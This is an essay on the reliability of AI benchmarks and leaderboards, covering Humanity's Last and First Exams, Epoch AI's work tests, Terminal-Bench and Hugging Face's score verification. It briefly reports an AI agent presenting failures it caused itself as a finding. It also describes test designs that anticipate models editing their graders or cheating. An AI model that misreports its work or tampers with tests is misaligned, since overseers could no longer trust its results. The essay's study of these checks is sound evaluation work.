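In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on a combined index of nine tests, replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined version from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It has 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers each question once, without tools, and another language model checks its answer against the reference. The result counts for 10% of the index.

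Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond that month, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%. Opus and Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but only 58% and 50% on knowledge. The models may be worse at recalling obscure facts than at working things out. But obscure facts are also harder to check than calculations, so more errors may remain in the knowledge half of the test. The announcement gives no error rate for either half, so it is hard to know how much of the gap is due to errors in the test.

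The Center for AI Safety also maintains HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that it has been correcting with internal checks and feedback from outside experts. For the September 2026 release, the organisers replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. This keeps the exam difficult but could reintroduce errors, because questions that strong models still fail are more likely than others to have wrong answers. The replacements therefore need more checking than the questions they replaced.

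### What the exam measured and what the prizes rewarded

The exam seems to have ranked models fairly well. Ansari and colleagues tested six models on its physics questions, and no model overtook another after they removed the faulty questions. Qwen3.8-27B remained last, although its score rose from 24.3% to 38.8%, and GPT-5.6-Sol remained first. This agrees with Moritz Hardt's argument that rankings are more stable than scores, but most of the gaps between these models were large.

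The audit did affect one close comparison, widening GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 from 0.3 points to 3.0. The auditors had checked only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed, so they removed faulty questions that had lowered its score and kept any that had lowered only its competitors' scores. Building a test from a model's failures has the opposite effect, putting that model at a disadvantage.

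The exam also gave good evidence that early models were overconfident. The organisers asked each model to state its confidence in every answer and compared this with its accuracy. GPT-4o was right 2.7% of the time, and its stated confidence was typically about 89 percentage points away from its accuracy. Even if 29% of the reference answers were wrong and GPT-4o had answered all of those questions correctly, its accuracy would have been only about 32%, still far below its stated confidence.

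For newer models, wrong reference answers could account for more of the apparent overconfidence, because some of the confident answers marked wrong may be right. The leading model on Scale Labs' leaderboard has a calibration error of 39 points, and Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the questions and reference answers.

The sound questions could also expose real weaknesses in models. One required the sum of the symmetry factors of some vacuum diagrams, which physicists use in quantum field theory. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves.

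The exam was much less suited to showing how far models were behind human experts. A test made of questions that models got wrong produces low scores even if the gap is small. This is Bowman and Dahl's objection, and it applies to the *Nature* paper, which takes the low scores as a sign of a "marked gap".

FutureHouse thinks the incentives caused the errors, and says they encouraged "gotcha" questions. To win a prize, a contributor had to write a question the models got wrong and then impress reviewers, who often couldn't tell whether the answer was right. These incentives probably did some harm. Contributors had a reason to look again at a question that models solved, but they had the least reason to recheck the ones that every model failed, where the answer was most likely to be wrong. Having their names attached to the questions presumably made some contributors more careful.

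However, the audits can't separate the effect of the prizes from the effect of the difficulty check. In the example of 1,000 submissions, a third of the surviving questions were faulty even though nobody wrote a trick question or wanted money.

### Which checks would have caught the errors

Some of the errors needed very little time to find. One physics question describes four stars as they appear to two observers and asks for the value of

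$$\frac{1-\cos\theta_{14}}{1-\cos\theta_{34}}$$

where each $\theta$ is the angle between a pair of stars. The reference answer was $-\sqrt{2}$. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the top nor the bottom of this fraction can be negative, and the answer can't be negative either. The contributor had the right algebra but made a mistake in the final arithmetic. The correct value is $2-\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.59, which is the answer GPT-5.6-Sol gave. A reviewer who checked only whether the answer was possible could have caught this within five minutes.

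Catching most of the errors would have required a second expert to solve the question before seeing the reference answer. When Ansari and colleagues audited *CMT-Benchmark*, they asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the solution, which makes reviewers less likely to accept a plausible but mistaken one. This also reveals missing assumptions, because a reviewer working without the solution has to notice that the question can't be answered without them.

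Solving every question would have been expensive. If each question took two hours to solve, the final 2,500 would take 5,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $500,000, as much as the entire prize pool. Spending five minutes on each of the 6,000 candidate questions would take only 500 hours.

The organisers could have reduced the amount of expert checking by using the models' answers to choose which questions to check. If several models independently give the same answer and it differs from the reference answer, the question should go to an expert for a full solution. HLE-Verified used models in a similar way to flag questions for closer examination. Agreement between models doesn't prove the reference answer wrong, because models often make the same mistakes. It is also little help with questions like the one about oganesson, where the dispute is over what the question means. At least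 two experts should review those questions, and the organisers should drop any on which the experts can't agree.

The prizes could also have encouraged accuracy if the organisers had withheld payment until someone else had independently reached the same answer. Checking each of the 550 prize-winning questions for two hours would have cost about $110,000 at the same hourly rate.

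## What a single failure shows about reliability and everyday use

If a contributor submits a question that a model got wrong, and two experts who solve it separately agree with the reference answer, the failure is genuine. It takes more evidence to show that the model is unreliable, or that nobody should use it for that kind of work, though people often make these claims after a single failure.

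| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The failure exists | One recorded example with a confirmed right answer |
| It happens at a certain rate | A count of all attempts, including successes, on inputs like the ones in question |
| It matters | Knowledge of who makes such requests, whether they would notice the error, and what it would cost them |

A single example shows that a failure exists, no matter how many attempts it took to find or why the finder was looking. It is enough to refute the claim that a model never does something, and it may be all a security team needs. A hospital choosing between two models also needs to know how often each one fails and how serious the consequences are.

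### A thousand clean trials and fifty failures

Imagine that a company draws 1,000 requests at random from those its users send to a chatbot, checks every answer and finds no mistakes. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/1000} \approx \frac{3}{1000} = 0.3\%$$

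The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. If the chatbot handles 10,000 requests a day, it could still fail up to 30 times a day. Ruling out more than one failure a day would take about 30,000 trials, and somebody would have to check every answer.

Those failures could also fall mostly on one group. If 2% of requests are in Welsh, the sample contains about 20 of them, and even if the model answers all of them correctly, its failure rate in Welsh could be as high as 14%. A few Welsh speakers looking for mistakes could find the problem in an afternoon.

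Now suppose that outsiders search for failures and send in 50, all wrong counts of objects in crowded photographs. Even if the model gets half of all such counts wrong, the number of failures users meet depends on how often they ask for such a count. They will meet 500 failures a day if one request in 10 is of this kind, but only one every 20 days if one in 100,000 is. The outsiders could have sent in the same 50 examples in either case. For the same reason, nobody can turn the success rates of the DEF CON contestants into a failure rate for ordinary users.

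The two kinds of evidence are more useful together. The clean sample puts the overall failure rate at no more than about 0.3%, so if half of these counts go wrong, they can't make up much more than 0.6% of requests. The company can use the search to identify what to fix and the sample to set a rough limit on how many people the fault affects.

Many published rates come from very few trials. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used web framework, runs each task in its coding test three times. Claude Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task worded like a report from a penetration test. This is fairly good evidence of a fault, because a model with a failure rate below 37% on such a task would fail three times in a row less than 5% of the time. Three successes would have been much weaker evidence of reliability, because a model that fails 63% of the time would still succeed three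 times in a row about 5% of the time. The newer Fable 5.1 completed around 95% of tasks in preliminary runs, and the project says the model "got unlucky" in the official one, but it may equally have been lucky in the preliminary runs.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam in November 2026 to measure how consistently models get easy questions right. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front aren't steaming. The answer is four.

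To find such prompts, Kelly and colleagues collected 500 examples from social media, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams, and sorted them into 23 narrow skills. They then wrote new prompts for each skill and ran each prompt four times on five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI). They kept a prompt only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. This is a much looser filter than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. A prompt that every model gets wrong 10% of the time has an 88% chance of being kept, and even one with a 1% error rate has an 18% chance.

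Each prompt also had to meet three criteria: simplicity (the task and the mistake are easy to explain), relatability (people can solve it without special knowledge) and shock value (a failure would look absurd in a model that can do much harder things). The researchers found 321 prompts that met all the requirements. The finished exam has 136 families of four prompts, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

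On the exam, pass@1 is how often a model is right on a single try, pass@4 is how often it is right at least once in four tries, and pass^4 is how often it is right on all four. The main measure, family pass^4, counts a family of related prompts only if the model is right on every run of every prompt. If each of the four prompts in a family gets four runs, the model needs 16 correct answers.

On family pass^4, the five best models ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest. They averaged 85.8%, compared with 96% to 98% on single tries and 100% when one success was enough. Weaker models were far less consistent. In a comparison of 12 of the 18 models tested, every model scored at least 98.5% when one success was enough, but the lowest family pass^4 was 18.6%. A user who sees that model succeed once on a task learns very little about how reliably it can do it.

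The drop from about 97% to 85.8% is smaller than it would be if errors were spread evenly. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, with errors occurring independently, would get 16 in a row right only

$$0.97^{16} \approx 61\%$$

of the time. Over the whole exam, 3% of the 2,176 answers is about 65 wrong answers. Scattered at random, they would spoil about 52 of the 136 families, but a score of 85.8% means that only about 19 were spoiled. The errors therefore seem to cluster in particular tasks. Kelly and colleagues report that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where letting models reason for longer helped much less than it did with text and symbols. Clustering is fairly good news for users, who can learn to check the counts and colours and worry less about the rest.

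The relevant score depends on how someone uses the model. A person who asks one of these questions once has about a 3% risk of getting a wrong answer, not 14%. A shop that uses a model to count items in 10,000 shelf photographs should expect hundreds of wrong counts if its photographs are about as difficult as the exam's prompts. Its staff will also want to know which kinds of photograph cause the errors. Kelly and colleagues designed the exam with this kind of automated work in mind, for which consistency is the right thing to measure.

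But neither figure is a failure rate for everyday requests, since the researchers left out prompts that all five models answered correctly every time. The mix of skills also depends partly on which prompts met the criteria. There are 13 families for following awkward instructions and only 2 for cause and effect, which is unlikely to match how often people need each skill. Rojas (2026) writes in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the results change who gets called the "most dependable AI". The results support a narrower claim, that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent of 18 models on these elementary tasks.

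The choice of the five models may also have slightly affected the ranking. Only one of them was from OpenAI, and Li's experiments suggest that filtering questions against a model can lower the scores of related models too.

### Does shock value help?

There is a good case for choosing failures that shock people. Someone who has read that a model solved a famous mathematics problem will assume that it can count mugs, and won't check. An absurd failure shows that this assumption is wrong, so publicising it may change what people check. The answers to such questions are also easy to verify. Confirming that there are four mugs without steam takes no expertise, so the exam should have far fewer wrong reference answers than Humanity's Last Exam.

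However, the most surprising errors are often not the most harmful, so selecting for shock value tends to leave out the mistakes that people are most likely to act on. If a model tells a shopper that a picture of six mugs shows nine, the shopper will probably notice, but a tenant given the wrong notice period in an otherwise sensible letter may send it. The exam's criteria would probably exclude the tenant's error, because it doesn't look absurd and noticing it takes legal knowledge. In the MonitrLLM pilot, too, students seemed to notice misunderstandings more reliably than factual errors.

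The criteria also favour weaknesses that are easy to describe. Two weeks before the exam came out, Mollick (2026) argued in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the unevenness of the best models is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes it harder to describe. The exam shows that simple errors still occur. Mollick's impression could still be accurate, because a model that gets 97% of deliberately awkward prompts right may make few such errors in a week of ordinary work. If the remaining weaknesses are hard to describe, a collection of prompts with easily explained failures will mostly miss them.

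Kelly and colleagues could have labeled each prompt for shock value instead of requiring it for inclusion. Readers could then have compared scores on the absurd failures with scores on the rest.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, based its evaluation on the jobs its staff already do. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an early version of the idea, which is to choose tasks that people do regularly at work, see how well AI does them, and repeat the test as models improve. Anson Ho, the researcher who first tried this, found that AI failed every task.

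The group has since expanded the experiment. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October 2026 round with six models and 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

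In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for the lead, each meeting an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees' work. If a person had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task. The researchers warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier criteria.

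The mistakes are more informative than the score. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Human evaluators can make the same error, which is another reason to check what caused a failure before drawing conclusions from it. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered graphic. People are unlikely to post a failure like this online, but an employer would care about it.

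Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A model can therefore rank first on that index and still fail to do the work of an Epoch employee.

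The work tasks and the index agree only roughly about which models are better. In October the index put GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166, but the two performed about equally on Epoch's work tasks. One attempt at each of 11 tasks is too little to detect a small difference, so these results barely conflict. For the November models, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the index although early feedback from users was unpromising. A few days of user comments can't settle which model is better either. The disagreement about how capable the models are matters more, because an employer needs assurance that a model can do the work, and the index only indicates relative ability.

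Epoch's result also has a selection effect. The group removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping the task makes sense if the aim is to track what models still can't do, but the score then leaves out part of Epoch's work where AI has succeeded. If the chart had stayed in as a twelfth task with full marks, a simple average of 65% would have risen to about 68%. Epoch disclosed the change, so readers can allow for it.

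The findings also apply mainly to Epoch, a small organisation with demanding standards, whose staff were judging work that might one day replace their own. Still, they know what an acceptable report or chart looks like there, and the test measures whether they could use the result, which a collection of failures can't show.

### What "breaking" a model leaves out

Thinking of evaluation as breaking a system is useful for finding rare faults and correcting people who treat a score of 98% as if it were 100%. But it encourages evaluators to sort results into broken and unbroken, and most work with language models produces results somewhere in between.

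A strict pass mark can hide a lot of partial success. AA-Briefcase, a test from Artificial Analysis, gives models projects that would take weeks and involve thousands of emails, messages and other files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. If a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 84% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 on only about 3% of tasks ($0.84^{20}$). "Fails 97% of tasks" and "meets 84% of the criteria" could therefore describe the same work. Someone who wants to hand over the whole task needs the first figure, while the second is closer to what someone who wants a draft needs to know.

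Even the share of acceptable results doesn't determine whether a model is useful. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* describes a test with no partial credit, in which the best system, OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-5.5, completed 26.2% of assignments correctly. Suppose that each assignment would take a person four hours, and the person checks the system's work before using it:

| Time to check the result | Time to put right a bad one | Average time per assignment |
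|---|---|---:|
| 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1.0 hours |
| 15 minutes | 4 hours (start again) | 3.2 hours |
| 2 hours | 4 hours (start again) | 5.0 hours |

The system saves three hours in the first case and wastes one in the third, even though its failure rate is the same in both. The calculation assumes that the person finds every mistake. If they miss some, the resulting harm may outweigh all the time saved.

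The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring usefulness directly. Human evaluators compare a model's work on a real freelance project with what a paid professional produced, and count the project as automated if the model's work is at least as good. When the index came out, the best result was 2.5% of projects. Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Both better models and better supporting software contributed to the rise. Someone looking for failures would find plenty at either date, but a list of them wouldn't show that the share of acceptable work had grown sixfold.

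A count of failures also doesn't show whether a model recovered from them. In the strategy game Slay the Spire, a player makes a long series of decisions and can still win after some poor ones. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty. If any bad move had counted as a failure, the figure would probably have been much lower. At the hardest setting, where players can recover from fewer mistakes, Astra won only 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for the best human players. How much an early error matters depends on how much room the task leaves to recover from it.

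In conversation, recovery often depends on the user, as in the MonitrLLM pilot, where most of the longer conversations ended without a failure. Humanity's First Exam allows no corrections, because each prompt gets a single reply. The leading models scored 100% when one success was enough, which suggests that asking again would often help. But the user has to know that the first answer was wrong, and someone who asked the model to count the mugs because they couldn't see the picture can't tell.

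## Who checks the scores and maintains the tests

Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models use a computer's command line, once included a task called YouTube-download. The maintainers removed it because nobody could reproduce its results, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. The task may have been good at first, but it depended on a website that the maintainers didn't control.

Tests go out of date in other ways too. Readers find wrong answers, as the HLE-Verified team did in Humanity's Last Exam. Solutions appear online, and newer models solve nearly every task. The people who could fix these problems also move on. In a comment on Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), a reader who works on a planning benchmark wrote that many valuable benchmarks fade away because their creators can't afford to keep a leaderboard running. Companies close leaderboards too. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*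 lists among its archived projects the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company tested over 11,000 models.

### How Hugging Face collects scores

Hugging Face launched Community Evals on 4 February 2026. It collects scores that other people report, because papers, developers and evaluation sites had been publishing different scores for the same models. Hugging Face doesn't run the tests itself.

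According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, someone registering a benchmark uploads the items as a dataset and adds an eval.yaml file, which describes how to run the test in a format based on the Inspect testing framework. The site checks the file automatically. The owner then asks Hugging Face to add the dataset to a list of approved benchmarks, so the company still decides which tests get an official leaderboard.

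Each score is stored as a short text file in the model's repository, the folder where its developer publishes the model's files. The file must include the benchmark, the task and the result. The date, the source and notes on the method are optional. Hugging Face collects these files from across its site and builds the leaderboards from them.

Anyone can add a score to any model by opening a pull request, a proposed change that the model's owner can accept or reject. The score appears immediately with a "community" label, but the model's developers can close the request or hide the result. An outsider who finds that a model scores ten points below its advertised figure therefore depends on the developer to leave that result visible. The site keeps a history of changes, which helps an investigator but not someone glancing at the leaderboard.

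A score gets a "verified" badge only if it comes with a valid token, which is cryptographic proof that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's computing service using Inspect. The token should rule out typing errors and invented numbers. But a developer can presumably start such a run for its own model, so the badge doesn't show that anyone independent ran the test, although Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes it as showing whether a result "has been independently verified".

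Other projects use "verified" differently. EvalEval's *Get a verified checkmark* comes from a project that collects evaluation results in a common format. The checkmark means only that an organisation submitted the score through its own account, and nobody has to rerun the evaluation.

### An audit by a competitor

*Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) reports that a Korean AI company, VIDRAFT, looked up the rows on Hugging Face's official leaderboards in October 2026. It found that 44 of the 49 official benchmarks had scores, with 1,108 rows from 102 organisations. None of the rows was verified, including the 44 in first place.

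VIDRAFT is not a neutral auditor, because its own models, listed under the name FINAL-Bench, led 11 of the boards. By late November, VIDRAFT (2026) was advertising first place on 16. However, it calls the work a self-audit, not third-party verification. Anyone can easily check the main finding by downloading the rows, and the finding casts as much doubt on VIDRAFT's first places as on anyone else's.

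Unverified scores may still be right, but the audit shows that readers have to take them on trust, often without knowing how the developer ran the test. All 11 of VIDRAFT's first-place scores came with notes on the method, but only 17 of the other 33 did.

Those notes can make a large difference when comparing scores. On AIME 2026, VIDRAFT's listed score is 100%, which it got by having the model answer each problem 16 times and taking the most common answer. The model's average accuracy was 98.75%. The runner-up scored 97.7%, so if that figure is an ordinary average, VIDRAFT's lead on the same basis is about 1 point rather than 2.3.

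Some of the leads are too small to mean anything. On MMLU-Pro, VIDRAFT's model beat the next one by 88.12% to 88.00%, or about 14 questions out of 12,032. Blanco gives a standard error of about 0.42 points for this gap. That calculation treats the two models' results as unrelated, which overstates the noise when both answer the same questions. But even a paired comparison would find a significant difference only if there were no more than about 54 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong:

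$$\frac{14.4}{\sqrt{54}}\approx 1.96$$

Two different models would almost certainly disagree on more questions than that. Few papers in the review of 445 benchmarks tested such differences either.

First place also depends on who has entered. MMMU-Pro and ExtractBench, two of the boards that VIDRAFT led, had 11 entries each. On BRIGHT, a document search test, VIDRAFT's system came first with 0.307, and BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, came second with 0.11. A model with no repository on Hugging Face can't appear on any of these boards.

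### How a task gets into Terminal-Bench

Outsiders write the items, called tasks, for Terminal-Bench, but a central team reviews them and runs a leaderboard. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has four main parts: a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution. The container is an isolated computer environment that gives every model the same starting point. A task might involve compiling a program, training a small model or repairing a faulty configuration.

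Terminal-Bench's *News* records a call for contributions to version 3.0 in March 2026, and the first 74 tasks came out that July. More than 100 people wrote or reviewed tasks. A contributor first submits a proposal, which a language model and human reviewers assess. The full task must then pass automatic checks, trial runs by AI agents and more human review before the maintainers add it, according to Terminal-Bench.

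Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), by Justin Bauer, one of the reviewers, explains what the main checks are for:

| Check | Fault it should catch |
|---|---|
| The reference solution must score 1 and doing nothing must score 0 | Tests that reject correct work or reward no work |
| Automated review against 35 criteria | Tests that nobody could anticipate from the instruction; tasks that are merely tedious |
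| Leading models try the task and reviewers read what they did | Failures caused by unclear instructions or a broken environment |
| Models receive instructions to cheat | Tests that a model can fool |

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had no equivalent of the first check, because no program can confirm an answer such as the translation of a Roman tombstone inscription. But the check shows only that the reference solution and the tests agree. If they don't match the contributor's instruction, the reference solution can pass the tests while a model that follows the instruction fails.

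Bauer studied whether the benchmark's hardest tasks could be solved at all and found a small number that couldn't. Some had tests that didn't match their instructions, and others allowed too little time. All of them had passed every check. Bauer's employer, Snorkel AI, sponsors the benchmark and sells data that it builds in the same way, so it has a reason to stress the need for careful review. But these are faults in a process Bauer helped run, which makes the account more credible.

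The maintainers also changed how they score a model's work. When a model finishes, the system copies the model's files into a second container and runs the tests there, because a model that could reach the tests might edit them. Keeping the files also lets the maintainers rescore old work after correcting a faulty test, without paying for a new run.

### Five versions in fifteen months

Snorkel AI lists the releases so far:

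| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder, more carefully chosen tasks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks fixed |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New set of tasks |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed and 20 revised (19 by the maintainers' count) |

Snorkel AI describes three kinds of fault that led to version 2.1. Outside software had changed since the contributors wrote the tasks, the limits on time or computing power were too tight for valid solutions, or the instructions didn't match the tests. After the repairs, at least one system had solved every task.

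By then the test no longer separated leading models well. The maintainers compared six models on both versions. Scores ranged from 74.6% to 83.8% on version 2.1 and from 14.3% to 33.8% on version 3.0. Claude Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 to 12.7 percentage points. The ranking changed slightly, with Grok 4.5 falling from second to fourth.

Version 4.0 is the current version. Terminal-Bench gives the reasons for the eight removals: two tasks had become too easy, two made models refuse, two had publicly available solutions, and two had unresolved faults or technical problems. The maintainers also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, because overly tight limits had caused some failures in version 3.0.

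Removing the two easy tasks did little harm. The maintainers count a task as saturated only if all the latest models solve it five times out of five, so removing one lowers those models' scores but doesn't change their order. Fable 5's 33.8% on version 3.0 amounts to about 25 tasks out of 74. Without two tasks that it always solved, the same model would have 23 out of 72, or 31.9%.

It is harder to decide whether to drop tasks that models refuse. A refusal may reflect a developer's safety policy and show little about the model's ability, which is a reason to drop the task. But a person with a legitimate request still doesn't get the work done, and if only some models refuse, dropping the task helps the models that refused.

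The maintainers fixed 31% of the tasks in version 2.0 and 26% of those in version 3.0, and tight limits were a problem both times. The 26% is high for tasks that had just been through an elaborate review. Some of the fixes were surely minor, but organisers who plan no work after the release will probably leave many faults in place.

The project now numbers its versions by what happens to old scores. When the first number changes, every model must run again. When the second changes, the maintainers only need to regrade the stored work, and when the third changes, the old scores remain valid. Avoiding reruns can save a lot of money. Claude Sonnet 5's leaderboard run used 21.6 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and Snorkel AI puts the cost of a run that size at $9,600.

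Artificial Analysis now lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 as retired and uses version 4.0 for 10% of its index. A related test, Terminal-Bench-Science, counts for another 15%, so the Terminal-Bench project now supplies a quarter of the index.

This upkeep does not make the tasks typical of ordinary work. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that tasks in tests of this kind often differ from what developers do, so a high score may not show competence at routine jobs. The paper promotes a rival benchmark and appeared before version 3.0, which added more kinds of work. But the maintainers also wanted very difficult tasks, and routine jobs are usually not very difficult.

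### Keeping answers out of training data

Maintainers have four main defences against contamination:

| Defence | How it works | Cost in openness |
|---|---|---|
| Marker strings | Every file carries a distinctive string, so that developers can filter it out of training data | None |
| Hidden items | Organisers keep the questions or answers private | Outsiders can't check them |
| Fresh items | Organisers keep adding items that existing models can't have seen | Little, since old items can be public |
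| Retired items | Maintainers remove items whose answers have leaked | Little, but scores from different versions aren't comparable |

Epoch AI notes that Terminal-Bench's files contain a marker string. The marker works only if developers look for it, and it doesn't cover solutions that people post without it. Terminal-Bench also lets models use the internet during the test and only tells them not to look for solutions. The maintainers call this "surprisingly effective", but they still had to remove the two tasks with public solutions.

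Hiding items gives stronger protection, and Artificial Analysis keeps five of its nine tests private, which make up 60% of its index. The protection is incomplete because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's computers. The small comparison by Akhtar and colleagues found no benefit from hiding items.

Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from correcting it. FutureHouse and the other auditors could find errors in Humanity's Last Exam only because its questions and answers were public. About a quarter of Terminal-Bench's tasks needed fixing even after a long review, so hidden tests probably contain many faults that outsiders can't report.

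New test items can soon end up in models' training data. Mathematics competitions supply new problems every year, and VIDRAFT reports a score of 100% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026. The HMMT problems date from February, so a model released in the autumn could have been trained on them.

Somebody also has to decide when to retire a test. Artificial Analysis has retired MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, but in October Hugging Face's leaderboards for MMLU-Pro and GPQA had 142 and 115 entries. Keeping these leaderboards may be sensible, because a test that no longer separates the best models can still separate small ones. But a reader who sees a new model in first place on one of them could easily take it for a leading model.

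### Items written with the help of models

A contributor can now ask a model to draft a task, its tests and its solution. Maintainers' published rules deal more with checking items than with who may write them. Terminal-Bench described the tasks in its first release as "hand-crafted", and *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, says each task has a human-written solution. The announcements of versions 3.0 and 4.0 focus on the checks a task must pass. Hugging Face doesn't ask at registration who wrote the items. *Global PIQA* let each group of contributors decide whether to use a model for first drafts.

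Judging an item by checks rather than by who wrote it is reasonable if the checks are good enough, because a faulty task is equally bad whether a person or a model wrote it. But a model that misunderstands the problem may write a solution and tests containing the same mistake, and the solution will then pass the reference check. Models may also find an item easier if a model from the same family helped write it. Organisers could deal with much of this by recording which model helped with each item and what it wrote. Anyone could then check whether models do unusually well on items drafted by themselves or by others in the same family.

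### Central teams and open submission

When models are tested with different settings, readers may mistake a difference in method for a difference in ability, as they could on the AIME board. A central team can avoid this by running every model with the same settings, but everyone then depends on that team's choices. *The Leaderboard Illusion* described how such choices can favour some companies.

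Running everything centrally also costs money, which often comes from the companies being ranked. Grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute pay for Terminal-Bench's leaderboard runs, and the first four have models on the leaderboard. This funding doesn't show that the results are biased. The tasks are public, as are the discussions where maintainers decide whether reported faults are real. Rerunning every model would still be harder without these sponsors.

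Open submission lets Community Evals include many more models and lets outsiders contradict a developer's figures. In practice, Blanco says, developers supply the scores for their own models in the vast majority of cases. The scores are therefore less independent than the design allows. Hugging Face said at the launch that other leaderboards and closed tests would remain crucial.

A central team should run close comparisons between models, because these need identical settings. Faulty test items are easier to find when many people look for them, and a project can open that search to everyone while keeping the scoring central, as Terminal-Bench does.

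### Records that would settle the question

To judge either system properly, outsiders need each model's result on every item, and ideally its full answer, rather than one number per model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OpenS2V-Eval* contains such results for a test of video generation, in a grid of 19 models and 181 items with 68% of the cells filled. Anyone with such a grid can remove an item that turns out to be faulty and recalculate the scores. They can also check whether a model does suspiciously better on old public items than on new ones.

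Each score also needs a note of the test's version, the number of attempts and how the tester combined them, any tools and time limits, who ran the test and who paid for it. Hugging Face could collect much of this information by making its optional notes compulsory. It could also show on the leaderboard how many submitted scores a model's developer had closed or hidden. Maintainers should keep all error reports, dated and including those they reject, so that others can see how long faults last.

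With those records, someone with no stake in the rankings could rerun a random sample of scores from each system and count how many differ from the published figure by more than chance would explain. If 5% of centrally produced scores and 15% of openly submitted ones failed this check, detecting the difference reliably would take about 140 reruns from each system. At $9,600 a run, 140 reruns would cost over $1.3 million, so the experiment would have to start with ordinary question-and-answer tests, which are far cheaper.
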